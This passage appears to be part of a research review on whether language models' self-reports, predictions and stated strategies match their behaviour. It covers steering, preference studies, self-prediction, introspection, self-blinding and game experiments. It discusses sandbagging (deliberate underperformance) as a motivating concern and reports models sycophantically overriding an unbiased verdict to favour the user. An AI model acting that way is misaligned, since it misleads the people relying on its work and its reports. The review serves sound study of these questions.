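If a model had a general appetite for risk that shaped both its answers and its choices, researchers might be able to find a direction in its activations that changes both. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, looked for such a direction in four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They steered each model while it answered two questionnaires, and separately while it played the card game and a similar game about pumping up a balloon. They used the same steering in both settings, so a difference in its effects can't be due to a difference in the steering.

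They built directions in nine ways, mostly by subtracting the average activations in one condition from those in a contrasting condition. Some directions came from descriptions of personality, such as a person who seeks thrills. Others came from instructions for a particular game, such as an instruction to flip as many cards as possible. A third group used no descriptions and instead contrasted situations in which the model chose many cards with situations in which it chose few. A direction counted as effective only if it moved the output much more than random directions did.

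The descriptions of personality changed what the models said in 31 of 40 tests but did not change their behaviour in any. Directions derived from the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests, with a typical effect about seven times as large as that of the task instructions, but hardly changed the questionnaire answers. A direction taken from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other.

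Only the task instructions moved both behaviour and self-report, in 11 of 16 tests of behaviour and 24 of 32 tests of self-report. Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that the wording was responsible, because "flip as many cards as possible" is about large numbers as well as risk. When they removed the components of the direction that corresponded to quantities, response formats and similar cues, 32% of the instructions' effect on behaviour remained. The same treatment left 74% of the effect of the model's own choices. However, taking risks in these games may simply mean choosing larger numbers, in which case the treatment removes part of what it was meant to isolate. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the cues may express part of the intended policy.

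They also steered along two directions at once, one that changes behaviour and one that changes self-report. When both pointed towards risk or both pointed away from it, statements and choices shifted together in 91% of cases. When one was reversed, they shifted in opposite directions in 77% of cases. A model could describe itself as more cautious while playing more recklessly, and little in the model prevented this mismatch.

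These results are evidence against a single internal control for risk-taking in these models, and they are consistent with the weak correlations for the card game in the questionnaire experiment. They do not rule out a common cause of some other form. Steering shows what can change an output, which may differ from what changes it without intervention, and the search covered only nine constructions in four small models.

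### Preferences that carry over

Models' answers match their behaviour in separate conversations much more closely when they are asked about their preferences and then asked for advice. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) tested five leading models, which they do not name. They were interested in *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms. A model could hardly sandbag for reasons of its own unless its preferences affected its behaviour without an instruction to act on them.

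They asked each model which it preferred in every pair of 72 potential donation recipients (2,556 pairs) and derived a ranking from its answers. When the model instead ranked 36 of the recipients all at once, the order was almost the same. In new conversations, the models then advised a user on which of two recipients to support. The ranking implied by this advice had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 with the preference ranking.

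The new conversations rule out context priming, so the stated preferences accurately reflected something stable. But asking a model which of two charities it prefers is close to asking which one a user should give to, so the test may have measured little more than whether the model gives the same judgement twice. The request for advice also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, to reduce refusals. Slama and colleagues note that this may have given the models permission to use their own preferences.

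Refusals bear less directly on the original question. The lower the models ranked an entity, the more attempts it took to get advice about it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. When three of the models refused to advise on their favourite entities, they said 96 to 99% of the time that the choice was a personal one for the user. For their least favourite entities, they gave this reason only 51 to 61% of the time and appealed to neutrality much more often. The reason they gave therefore varied with their preferences, although both reasons sound like principles that would apply to any charity.

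Models' preferences are even less closely related to their performance. Slama and colleagues gave the models reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the beneficiary, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no relation. On complex tasks that required a series of actions, they found no effect of preference. However, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task of that kind did depend on who would receive the resulting donation. Whether models work harder for causes they favour is therefore unsettled, and we can't infer it from their advice.

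### Self-descriptions across many models

General personality questions could fail because psychologists wrote them for people. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about what language models do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and giving way to the user. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Their answers were highly consistent and fell into five traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same traits.

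Models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at 0.09 on average. Verbosity was the exception, at 0.40, but with only 25 models the true correlation could still be zero. The result for caution is the most informative because raters agreed most about that trait, yet their ratings correlated with the models' self-descriptions at −0.14. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

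This comparison differs from the one in the intention experiment. Contreras asked whether models that call themselves cautious behave more cautiously than other models, while Kocielnik and colleagues asked whether a single model's ratings track its own behaviour from run to run. The items also describe general tendencies rather than behaviour on a particular task. A model could fail the first test and pass the second, and Claude 4.5 Haiku may be an example.

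Models sometimes describe themselves less favourably than their behaviour warrants. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), questionnaire answers and behaviour in concrete scenarios differed by 22.7 percentage points on average. The gap was widest for rash action under strong emotion, where models often claimed to be more impulsive than they were. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a more familiar discrepancy in social dilemmas, where models expressed more concern for others and for the environment when asked about their preferences than they showed in their choices.

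Contreras also had three language models judge the replies. On responsiveness, a trait close to general helpfulness, the tested models' self-descriptions correlated with the model judges' ratings at 0.53 but with the human ratings at only 0.18. The difference rests on a single test that barely reached significance. If it holds up, a developer who relied only on model judges would conclude that models describe their own helpfulness fairly well, even though human ratings of the same replies would give that conclusion little support.

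## Models predicting their own answers

Questionnaires about intentions cover a model's policies or general habits, while *self-prediction* covers its response to one particular prompt. The experimenter asks the model to predict its answer, then gives it the same prompt in a fresh context and compares the answer with the prediction. The model can't see its prediction when it answers, which rules out constraint, so a match is evidence of report, provided that guesswork and general knowledge don't explain it. But because the model sees the prompt while predicting, it may work out an answer without writing it down and then describe that answer, which it couldn't do for a task it had not seen.

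### Training a model on its own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) introduced this test. In one example, the model must predict the second character of the response it would give if asked for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji". When asked for the next country in a separate context, the model answers "Togo", so the correct prediction is "o". Binder and colleagues asked for a property of the answer because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the hypothetical and simply answer the question. They also ruled out chain of thought, so the model could not write a trial answer first.

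Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then *fine-tuned* them, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. Each model learned from 30,000 examples of its own behaviour on six sets of tasks and was then tested on six new sets. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The new tasks used properties that the models had already been trained to predict. For example, the first version of the paper explains that a model might learn to predict the second character of its continuations of Wikipedia sentences and then have to predict the second character of an animal's name.

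Higher accuracy alone would not show that a model had special knowledge of itself, because the examples may contain enough information for anyone to predict its behaviour. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the first one's behaviour, using the same number and mix of examples.

| Model whose answers had to be predicted | Accuracy when it predicted itself | Accuracy when the other model predicted it |
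|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

They attribute the difference to *privileged access*, the ability to learn something about oneself that an outsider with the same evidence cannot. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the advantage can't be due to one model being more capable. A lack of examples doesn't explain it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples. However, the advantage was only 0.8 points for the older GPT-3.5.

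The trained models also learned how likely their different answers were, although their training examples contained only the most likely one. Suppose a model asked for an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfect predictor would give "a" a 70% probability of being the second letter. On a task of this kind, Llama's average error in such probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after it was trained to predict its own behaviour, compared with 21.3 for another model trained to predict Llama's behaviour.

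In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had already learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these answers involved predicting anything. On new prompts where the model's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorised facts about its old behaviour, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often. The predictions seem to draw at least partly on whatever produces the answers, though most of them were still wrong.

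Binder and colleagues suspect *self-simulation*, in which the network computes its answer internally and then extracts the property. Given "Near the summits of Mount", it might compute "Fuji" and then extract the second letter, "u". Self-simulation would also explain the limits of this ability. The trained GPT-4o could not beat the simple baseline when predicting the third word of its own output, and models struggled to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. The third word depends on two words the model has not yet chosen, and a character's name may depend on many more. A plan for a long task poses the same difficulty because the later steps depend on the results of the earlier ones.

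### Which of two rules

In one test from *Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine, Chughtai and colleagues, 2024), the model has to state which of two equally applicable decision rules it will use, which is closer to stating a plan. The test is part of a collection of over 13,000 questions about what models know of themselves and their situation, divided into seven categories of task, according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025).

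In a simple test, a model might see four labelled examples: two red squares marked A and two blue circles marked B. Both colour and form fit these labels, so it could sort new shapes by either. The experimenter asks which rule it will use, then shows it the same examples in a fresh context and asks it to label a red circle. If it answers A, it went by colour, and if it answers B, it went by form. Neither answer is more correct, so being good at the task doesn't help the model predict which one it will give. The model's statement is a plan because it has to name its rule before it sees the red circle.

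Models did barely better than the 50% expected from guessing between two rules. This is evidence that they could not report which rule they would follow, but only if they followed one consistently enough to put the noise ceiling well above chance.

Training a model to predict its single answers doesn't seem to fill the gap. Binder and colleagues tested their trained models on the same collection and found an improvement on one task that resembled the training, but no consistent improvement on the others. The models also failed to predict when their own answers would be biased towards an opinion. An employer checking a hiring model would find it more useful to know about such bias than to know the second letter of the model's reply.

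### Preferences that common sense cannot guess

A model might correctly predict that it will choose applicant A without being able to report that the applicant's experience decided the choice. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report how much weight they give each consideration. They first gave the models preferences that nobody could guess.

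They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 fictional decision-makers, each with one kind of decision to make. "Macbeth" always chose between apartments, for example, and "Thor" between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute, Plunkett and colleagues drew a weight at random between −100 and +100. The decision-maker chose the option with the higher score:

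score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here each x is the option's value on an attribute, converted to a common scale, and each w is the weight of that attribute. In an invented example with only two attributes, suppose Macbeth's weights are +40 for natural light and −80 for ceiling height. A bright apartment with high ceilings (values of 0.9 and 0.7) scores 36 − 56 = −20. A darker one with low ceilings (0.3 and 0.1) scores 12 − 8 = 4, so Macbeth chooses the darker one. The models learned from 50 choices by each decision-maker, without access to the weights.

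Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make 50 new choices for each decision-maker, each in a separate context. They used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best explained these choices. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had largely worked. Finally, again in separate contexts, they showed the models more pairs of options and asked them to report how heavily they were weighing each attribute, without stating a choice.

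The table gives the correlation between the weights that models reported and the weights that the trained models used.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Also trained to report weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Random weights matter because a model could otherwise succeed by describing ordinary tastes. Most buyers like high ceilings, so a model that said it liked them too would usually be right. With random weights, it was just as likely to have learned to avoid them. The untrained models show that common sense could contribute little. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, because choices and reports came in separate contexts.

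For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on examples giving the correct weights for half the decision-makers and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves, so the models were never tested on weights they had been shown. Training on these examples also made the models more accurate about preferences that did not come from fine-tuning, which suggests that they had not just learned to recite the new weights.

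Yet the model may have answered from a stored fact rather than by examining its own decision-making. While learning to make Macbeth's choices, it may have stored the fact that Macbeth avoids high ceilings, which a reader could also infer from the same 50 choices. It could then recall that fact when asked and use another part of the network to choose. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether their models introspect. Researchers could test this by steering the model to change its preferences, without giving it new examples to learn from, and then asking again. Its report should change if it is based on the preferences themselves, but stay the same if it is based on a stored fact.

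The experiment also doesn't establish privileged access in Binder and colleagues' sense, because an outsider who saw the 50 training choices could estimate the weights too. A report based on a stored fact can still be true, and an employer might be content with one. But further training could make the report false by changing how the model decides without updating what it has stored about itself.

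### Predicting the conclusion of one's own reasoning

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested self-simulation on a harder task than predicting an immediate answer. Models had to predict the conclusion they would reach after a chain of thought. The researchers used 196 ethical dilemmas, selected from 750 because three other models disagreed about what to do. For each dilemma, they estimated how likely the model was to choose each of two actions in three ways: from its immediate answer, from its prediction of what it would conclude after reasoning, and from the conclusion it did reach. They averaged each estimate over several runs.

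To compare the estimates, they used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ:

KL(p ‖ q) = p(A) ln[p(A)/q(A)] + p(B) ln[p(B)/q(B)]

Here p is the conclusion after reasoning and q is the immediate answer or the prediction. If the model ends up 80% in favour of action A, a prediction of 70% is off by about 0.03 by this measure, while an immediate answer of 30% is off by about 0.53.

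GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to the conclusions it reached after reasoning than its immediate answers were, so it seems to have partly predicted how reasoning would change its answers. Across four kinds of task, models also predicted their own behaviour better, on average, than other models did (p = 0.021). Naphade and colleagues got these results without the fine-tuning that Binder and colleagues had needed, and conclude that leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour.

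Predictions could score better than immediate answers just because a request to predict makes the model more cautious. The divergence penalises confident errors heavily, so in the example, a model that knew nothing about its future conclusion and always predicted 50% would be off by about 0.19, much better than 0.53.

An experiment on another model, Qwen3-32B, raises a related possibility. Asked for a prediction, it drew on a wider range of the words in the prompt than when it answered immediately. Naphade and colleagues conjecture that this led to a broader analysis of the dilemma, as a chain of thought would. If so, the model may have come closer to its later conclusion by thinking more about the dilemma, without consulting any knowledge of itself. The comparison with other models is better evidence for privileged access, though it deserves a replication. (The study credits its closest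 precedent to a reference that has only a placeholder for an identifying number.)

### Self-descriptions that fit any assistant

People who ask a model about itself usually want to know how it tends to behave, such as how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure. The evidence that models have privileged access to these tendencies is much weaker. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often such behaviours occurred, using nine sets of tests on 12 models or settings, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They then asked each model to estimate its own rates under different conditions, such as how often it would give in to pressure on questions about each school subject.

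| What the prediction was based on | Average correlation with measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, with a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model asked about itself, with its measured results under other conditions | 0.19 |
| A separate model, with the same results | 0.28 |
| Model asked about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model asked about "capable AI agents in general", with the exact questions | 0.28 |
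| Other models asked about themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 |

More information improved the predictions, but models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. A separate model made better use of the measured results than the model that had produced them. Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with the behaviour of every model and found that the answers fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than the others'. They conclude that models apply to themselves a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about assistants. The larger models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

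In tests where a high rate would be harmful, models' estimates for themselves were lower than their estimates for AI agents in general, by 0.15 when they had only a description and by 0.09 when they saw the exact questions. A developer who has to rely on asking a model would get a less flattering answer, and one at least as accurate, by asking about AI agents in general.

These results do not fully show that models know nothing specific about themselves. Some behaviour hardly varies between models, so self-knowledge could add little to predictions of it. On tests of capability, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model, although on some tests of agents it was about 97%. When models could see the questions, their predictions also carried a little information beyond the average behaviour of the other models, with a correlation of 0.12 after accounting for that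 average. Blandfort and Pawar note that this could come from reading the questions well, which needs no self-knowledge.

They suggest why Binder and colleagues got a more positive result. When a model processes a prompt, it computes what it needs to produce the next word, so training may connect that information to a prediction. But the model doesn't compute a rate across hundreds of conversations during any one of them. That rate depends on how the network behaves in all of them, so the model could report it only if it had stored it as a fact. Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach such facts by fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour in their records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their statements partly described how they had behaved before. The gains didn't transfer broadly to other behaviour.

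### The dispute over privileged access

The disagreement is partly about what counts as privileged access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) requires a process that gives more reliable information about a system's internal states than an outsider could get using no more computation. Its example is someone who wakes up, reads a thermometer that an experimenter has used on them, and announces that they have a fever. The announcement is true, but it doesn't show privileged access, because anyone could have read the thermometer.

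Song and colleagues asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after writing a sentence meant to be crazy and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and did no better than chance on either. This is weak evidence about plans, because software normally applies the temperature after the network has finished its computation for a word, so the network may hold no trace of it for the model to report.

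Song and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues' result as evidence of privileged access in larger, fine-tuned models. But Song and colleagues' own definition might exclude that result, because if the model predicts its answer by simulating itself, an outsider with access to the model could run the prompt and read the answer, which would take about as much computation and be more reliable. Binder and colleagues' definition is easier to meet because it compares the model with an outsider who has only examples of its past behaviour.

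*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) offers a different kind of evidence that models can access their internal states. Like Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Lindsey injected concepts into models' activations and tested whether the models detected them. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before they had written anything from which they could have inferred it.

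Lindsey also tested whether a model can recognise its own intentions. He placed an irrelevant word, such as "bread", in the model's reply, and the model then described it as an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that word, the model described the word as intended. It seems to have compared the word with a record of its earlier state, unlike the people in the choice-blindness experiment who missed the swapped photographs. Lindsey stresses that these abilities are "highly unreliable" and that models usually fail.

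Singh and colleagues accept that an experiment like Binder and colleagues' can establish privileged access, but they argue that introspection in a strong sense also requires the model to represent its own states *as* states, for instance by registering that its answer was a guess. In their view, a model that simulates itself only runs its ordinary process and reports the result. They compare this to a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal number crosses a threshold. The message could be reliable without the program monitoring anything in the relevant sense.

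Singh and colleagues then tested whether the models in the injection experiments had detected only that something was unusual. In a third condition, they left the activations alone and added a sentence to the prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which could tell an injection from no injection, often described this as an injection too. The models still failed to tell the two apart when the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as a separate option, so this explanation may be correct. The researchers could not run the test on the Claude model that Lindsey had used. They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but they do not claim that models lack the ability.

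A stated plan can be a report without meeting this second condition, because it only has to describe correctly what the model was going to do. Binder and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that models can do this, but only for short answers to prompts included in their input. How a model makes its prediction still matters because it affects where the prediction is likely to fail. Predictions based on self-simulation should be poor for long outputs, and those based on stored facts should fail after the model changes.

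### Running a copy instead of guessing

Self-prediction is even harder when the model must ignore something it knows. For example, an employer might ask what the model would have decided if it had not known an applicant's race or gender. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this with 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. They could check the answers exactly by removing the race and gender from the text and running the model again.

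The table shows how far the models' answers were, on average, from the answers they gave when they really didn't know. The unit is the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no", so 1.34 means the odds typically changed by a factor of about four.

| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
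| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a version of the case without them, placed in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, and asking directly for the blind answer moved them furthest. The instructions somewhat reduced the average differences between groups, but a model can treat groups more equally on average while its decisions in individual cases move further from those it would make blind. In a scholarship case, GPT-4.1 favoured men by default and women when asked to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender.

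This failure is compatible with Binder and colleagues' success. Their models could simulate an answer to a prompt as written. Here, the models had to ignore details that were still in the context and could affect the simulation as much as they affected an ordinary answer.

A model can consult a copy of itself that has never seen the details instead of guessing how it would answer without them. Christian and Mazor call this *self-blinding*. They gave each model a tool for sending a prompt to a copy in a fresh context. When asked to answer as if it didn't know the details, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 35% of cases and Qwen in 8%. Pronouns revealed the applicant's gender in 18% of GPT-4.1's requests and 65% of Qwen's.

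Christian and Mazor therefore gave the models answers from properly blinded copies of themselves and checked whether they followed them. Both models mostly did. Their final answers were closer to the blinded answers than when they received only instructions, and showed no significant bias for or against any group. The employer could also remove the names and run the model again, without relying on the model's self-description.

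The models followed the copy less often when the user had a stake in the answer. In 60 disputes between the user and another person, the copy's prompt did not identify which one was the user. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. Christian and Mazor infer that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they had been given the unbiased answer and overrode it. But the models had also been given the user's identity, which could have biased how they treated the copy's verdict just as it had biased their original answers, without any decision to favour the user.

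## Games: declared strategies and secret words

A plan is hard to score when it doesn't cover the situation the model ends up in. Games avoid this problem because their rules determine every situation a player can face. In game theory, a *strategy* specifies what the player will do in each one. If a player declares a strategy before the game starts, an experimenter can check each move against it.

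### Choices stated in advance

Economists have asked people for complete strategies since 1967, when Reinhard Selten introduced the *strategy method*. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a receiver part of a sum of money. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a receiver refuses $2 in ordinary play, her refusal does not show how she would have answered other offers. Under the strategy method, she states her answer to every possible offer before she learns the real one.

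The experimenter then carries out whichever answer applies, and the participant can't change it. Her answer is therefore binding by design, but it may not match what she would have done if she had simply received the offer and replied. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, surveyed 29 comparisons between the strategy method and ordinary play. There was no difference in sixteen, a difference in four, and mixed results in nine. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, add that Brandts and Charness found no case in which the strategy method created an experimental effect absent from ordinary play.

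However, the strategy people state can depend on how they are asked, even when two questions let them describe the same course of play. Hu and colleagues used the *centipede game*, in which two players take turns and each can either pass or end the game by taking the larger share of a pot. When people only had to name the turn at which they would stop, they stopped later than in ordinary play. When they had to state a choice for every turn, including turns they would never reach, their choices did not differ significantly from ordinary play in five of the six games.

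Chen and Schonger give another reason for caution in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II*. A decision about one situation can affect how a person feels about another. For example, a receiver who has already declared that she would refuse $1 might feel freer to accept $3. In ordinary play, she would not have made the first declaration.

### Strategies written by models

An experimenter can ask a language model for a strategy without forcing the model to follow it. Sreedhar and Chilton (2024), in *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*, did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. The models wrote strategies for five rounds of the ultimatum game, with $1 at stake in each, and then played. Each player had a "greedy" or "fair" personality.

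In one arrangement, a single model wrote both players' strategies and then all five rounds. In the other, two separate agents played each other, and neither could see the other's personality or strategy. Sreedhar and Chilton checked whether each strategy was complete and whether the players followed it. One greedy proposer's strategy, to offer $0.10 and add $0.05 after every refusal, was incomplete because it left out what to do if the receiver accepted.

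| | Runs in which both strategies were complete | Runs with a departure from the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-3.5 model playing both sides | 65% | 9 of 40 |
| One GPT-4 model playing both sides | 55% | 5 of 40 |
| Two GPT-3.5 agents | 90% | 0 of 40 |
| Two GPT-4 agents | 95% | 0 of 40 |

The last column comes from the study's breakdown of errors. The study's introduction gives only one departure in 40 runs for the single model, which does not match the breakdown. By either figure, the models were better at following strategies than at writing complete ones. All five of GPT-4's departures occurred in runs that also had a faulty strategy.

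Some of the strategies allowed almost any move, which makes perfect adherence less impressive. In a game that Sreedhar and Chilton reproduce, a fair proposer planned to lower its offer from $0.50 to $0.40 if the receiver accepted "several offers in a row". It did so after three acceptances, but doing so after two or four would also have fitted the plan. The receiver planned to "consider" lowering its threshold by the final round, which was consistent with either lowering it or keeping it the same.

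The experiment also can't show whether the strategies constrained the play. Sreedhar and Chilton were studying how well models simulate people, so they never deleted or swapped the strategies, which stayed in view or in the agent's memory throughout. They also instructed the single model to follow the strategies.

### Strategies that call for chance

Some games reward unpredictability. In *matching pennies*, two players each lay down a coin at the same time. The first player wins if the coins show the same side, and the second wins if they differ. If the first player shows heads 70% of the time, the second can always show tails and win 70% of the rounds. A player can avoid being exploited only by showing each side half the time, in an unpredictable order. A *mixed strategy* gives each choice a probability. One choice can't show whether a player is following such a strategy, so an experimenter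 has to observe many.

A player can go wrong by picking the wrong probabilities or by failing to carry out the right ones. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested these two steps separately on six models. The first test used a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. In one variant, the players, called Row and Column, could win these amounts:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
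|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $80, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

Suppose Column plays Left with probability q. On average, Row then wins 80q + 10(1 − q) by playing Top and 10q + 20(1 − q) by playing Bottom. These averages are equal when q = 1/8. At any other value, Row can gain by always playing whichever option wins more on average, so Column should play Left one time in eight. The same calculation with Column's prizes shows that Row should play Top half the time. This pair of strategies is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

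Row's own prizes don't affect how often Row should play Top. If the $80 falls to $20, Column should play Left half the time instead of one time in eight, but Row should still play Top half the time. This is counterintuitive, because a large prize for Top seems like a reason to play it. With the largest prize, the six models played Top in 95 to 99.7% of replies when they reasoned first. People did so 96% of the time in the experiment Foster took the game from.

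Foster read 48 randomly selected replies from Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and in 45 of them the model nevertheless calculated the correct probabilities. In all 48, the model then argued for a single option. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. Every reply has to end in a single choice, but the models were wrong to make the same choice nearly every time. For 65 of the 72 versions of Row's prompt with the two larger prizes, Gemma 4 chose Top in all 40 replies.

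An average can hide the effect of option order. With the smallest prize, Gemma 4 chose the first option listed in all 1,440 of its replies as Row. Because Foster had put Top first in half the prompts, the model played Top 50.0% of the time, exactly as the equilibrium requires. A plan-first test that compared only this percentage with a declared "half the time" would have recorded a perfect match.

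### Carrying out given probabilities

Foster's second test, the *stated-strategy task*, removes the opponent and the prizes. For example, the model is told to choose J with probability 1/3 and F with probability 2/3. Despite the task's name, the experimenter sets these probabilities, and the model only has to follow them. Foster tested nine probabilities from 1% to 99% and started a new conversation for each choice.

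When the models reasoned first, they almost completely failed to choose letters at the rates they were given. When the two probabilities differed, Haiku, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the likelier letter, and the other two models nearly always did, so a model told to choose J one time in three hardly ever chose it. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8's average error from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points.

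The written reasoning sometimes described a random procedure that can't have decided the answer. A keyword search found phrases reporting the result of an imagined draw, such as a number that had come up, in 64.5% of Gemma 4's replies. Real draws would have selected the less likely letter about 17% of the time when the probabilities were unequal, but Gemma 4 never selected it in 3,840 replies.

In another condition, the models could request a random number between 0 and 1. To choose J with probability 1/3, for example, a model could request a number and choose J if it was below 0.333. The table shows how many percentage points, on average, the models' choices were from the prescribed or equilibrium probabilities.

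| | Stated-strategy task, no tool | Stated-strategy task, with tool | Game, no tool | Game, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 17.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 19.5 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 17.1 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 18.5 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 22.2 | 8.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 25.2 | 5.4 |

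A player with exactly the right probabilities would still show an error of about 1 to 2.5 points by chance. In the stated-strategy task, the tool brought every model close to that level. The models used the tool for nearly every decision and almost always followed a rule that gave the right probability.

In the game, the models had to decide whether to randomise, and the tool helped much less. Gemma 4 requested a number in 98% of decisions with the smallest prize but in only 7% with the two larger ones. The other task had shown that it could carry out a mixed strategy, but here it mostly didn't adopt one. Nemotron requested numbers in 94% of decisions with the larger prizes, but it seems to have chosen the wrong probabilities, since as Column it played Left 31% of the time when the correct rate was 12.5%. Foster estimates that an opponent who had studied a model's choices could still win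 about 4 to 14% more than the equilibrium amount against four of the models. The estimated gain against Haiku and Luna was not distinguishable from zero.

The models still failed to randomise when they could see their own past choices. Foster had them make ten choices in a row, with the earlier ones listed in the prompt. When the probabilities were equal, five of the six models moved close to 50%, but they did so by switching letters in 80 to 99% of consecutive choices, which made each choice predictable from the one before. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, a split expected in only about a quarter of random sequences. With a target of one third, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 kept to a quota of three in ten, while the other four models still chose the likelier letter nearly every time.

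Foster's models never declared a mixed strategy of their own, so the experiment doesn't measure whether they would follow one. But if a model without a tool announces that it will choose A a third of the time and then never chooses it, it may have been unable to carry out the plan.

### A secret word that nobody wrote down

In all these experiments, the model stated its strategy. A model can also claim to have made a commitment without saying what it is. In Hangman, for example, the host thinks of a secret word and shows only the number of letters. The other player guesses letters, and the host reveals where each one occurs. A model hosting the game will typically announce that it has thought of a word.

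*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model hosting the game has a secret word at all. Chat systems usually discard a model's hidden reasoning after each reply, so a word chosen there is gone by the next turn. When Baldelli and colleagues tried the game on Gemini 3 in November 2025, the summary of its reasoning in the first turn showed it choosing "GALAXY". When they later asked whether the word contained an A, the model answered no, and the summary for that turn listed the word as "JUNGLE".

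A single game can't reveal the problem reliably, because a host that makes up a new word each turn can still give consistent answers. Baldelli and colleagues therefore split each game into branches after four turns. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they restarted from the same point and asked "Is the secret word…?" about one of five candidates, including the revealed word. All five fitted the letters and gaps shown so far. To pass, the model had to answer yes to the word it had revealed and no to the other four, without having leaked the word during the game.

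They ran 50 games for each model and condition. The table shows how often the models passed.

| | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
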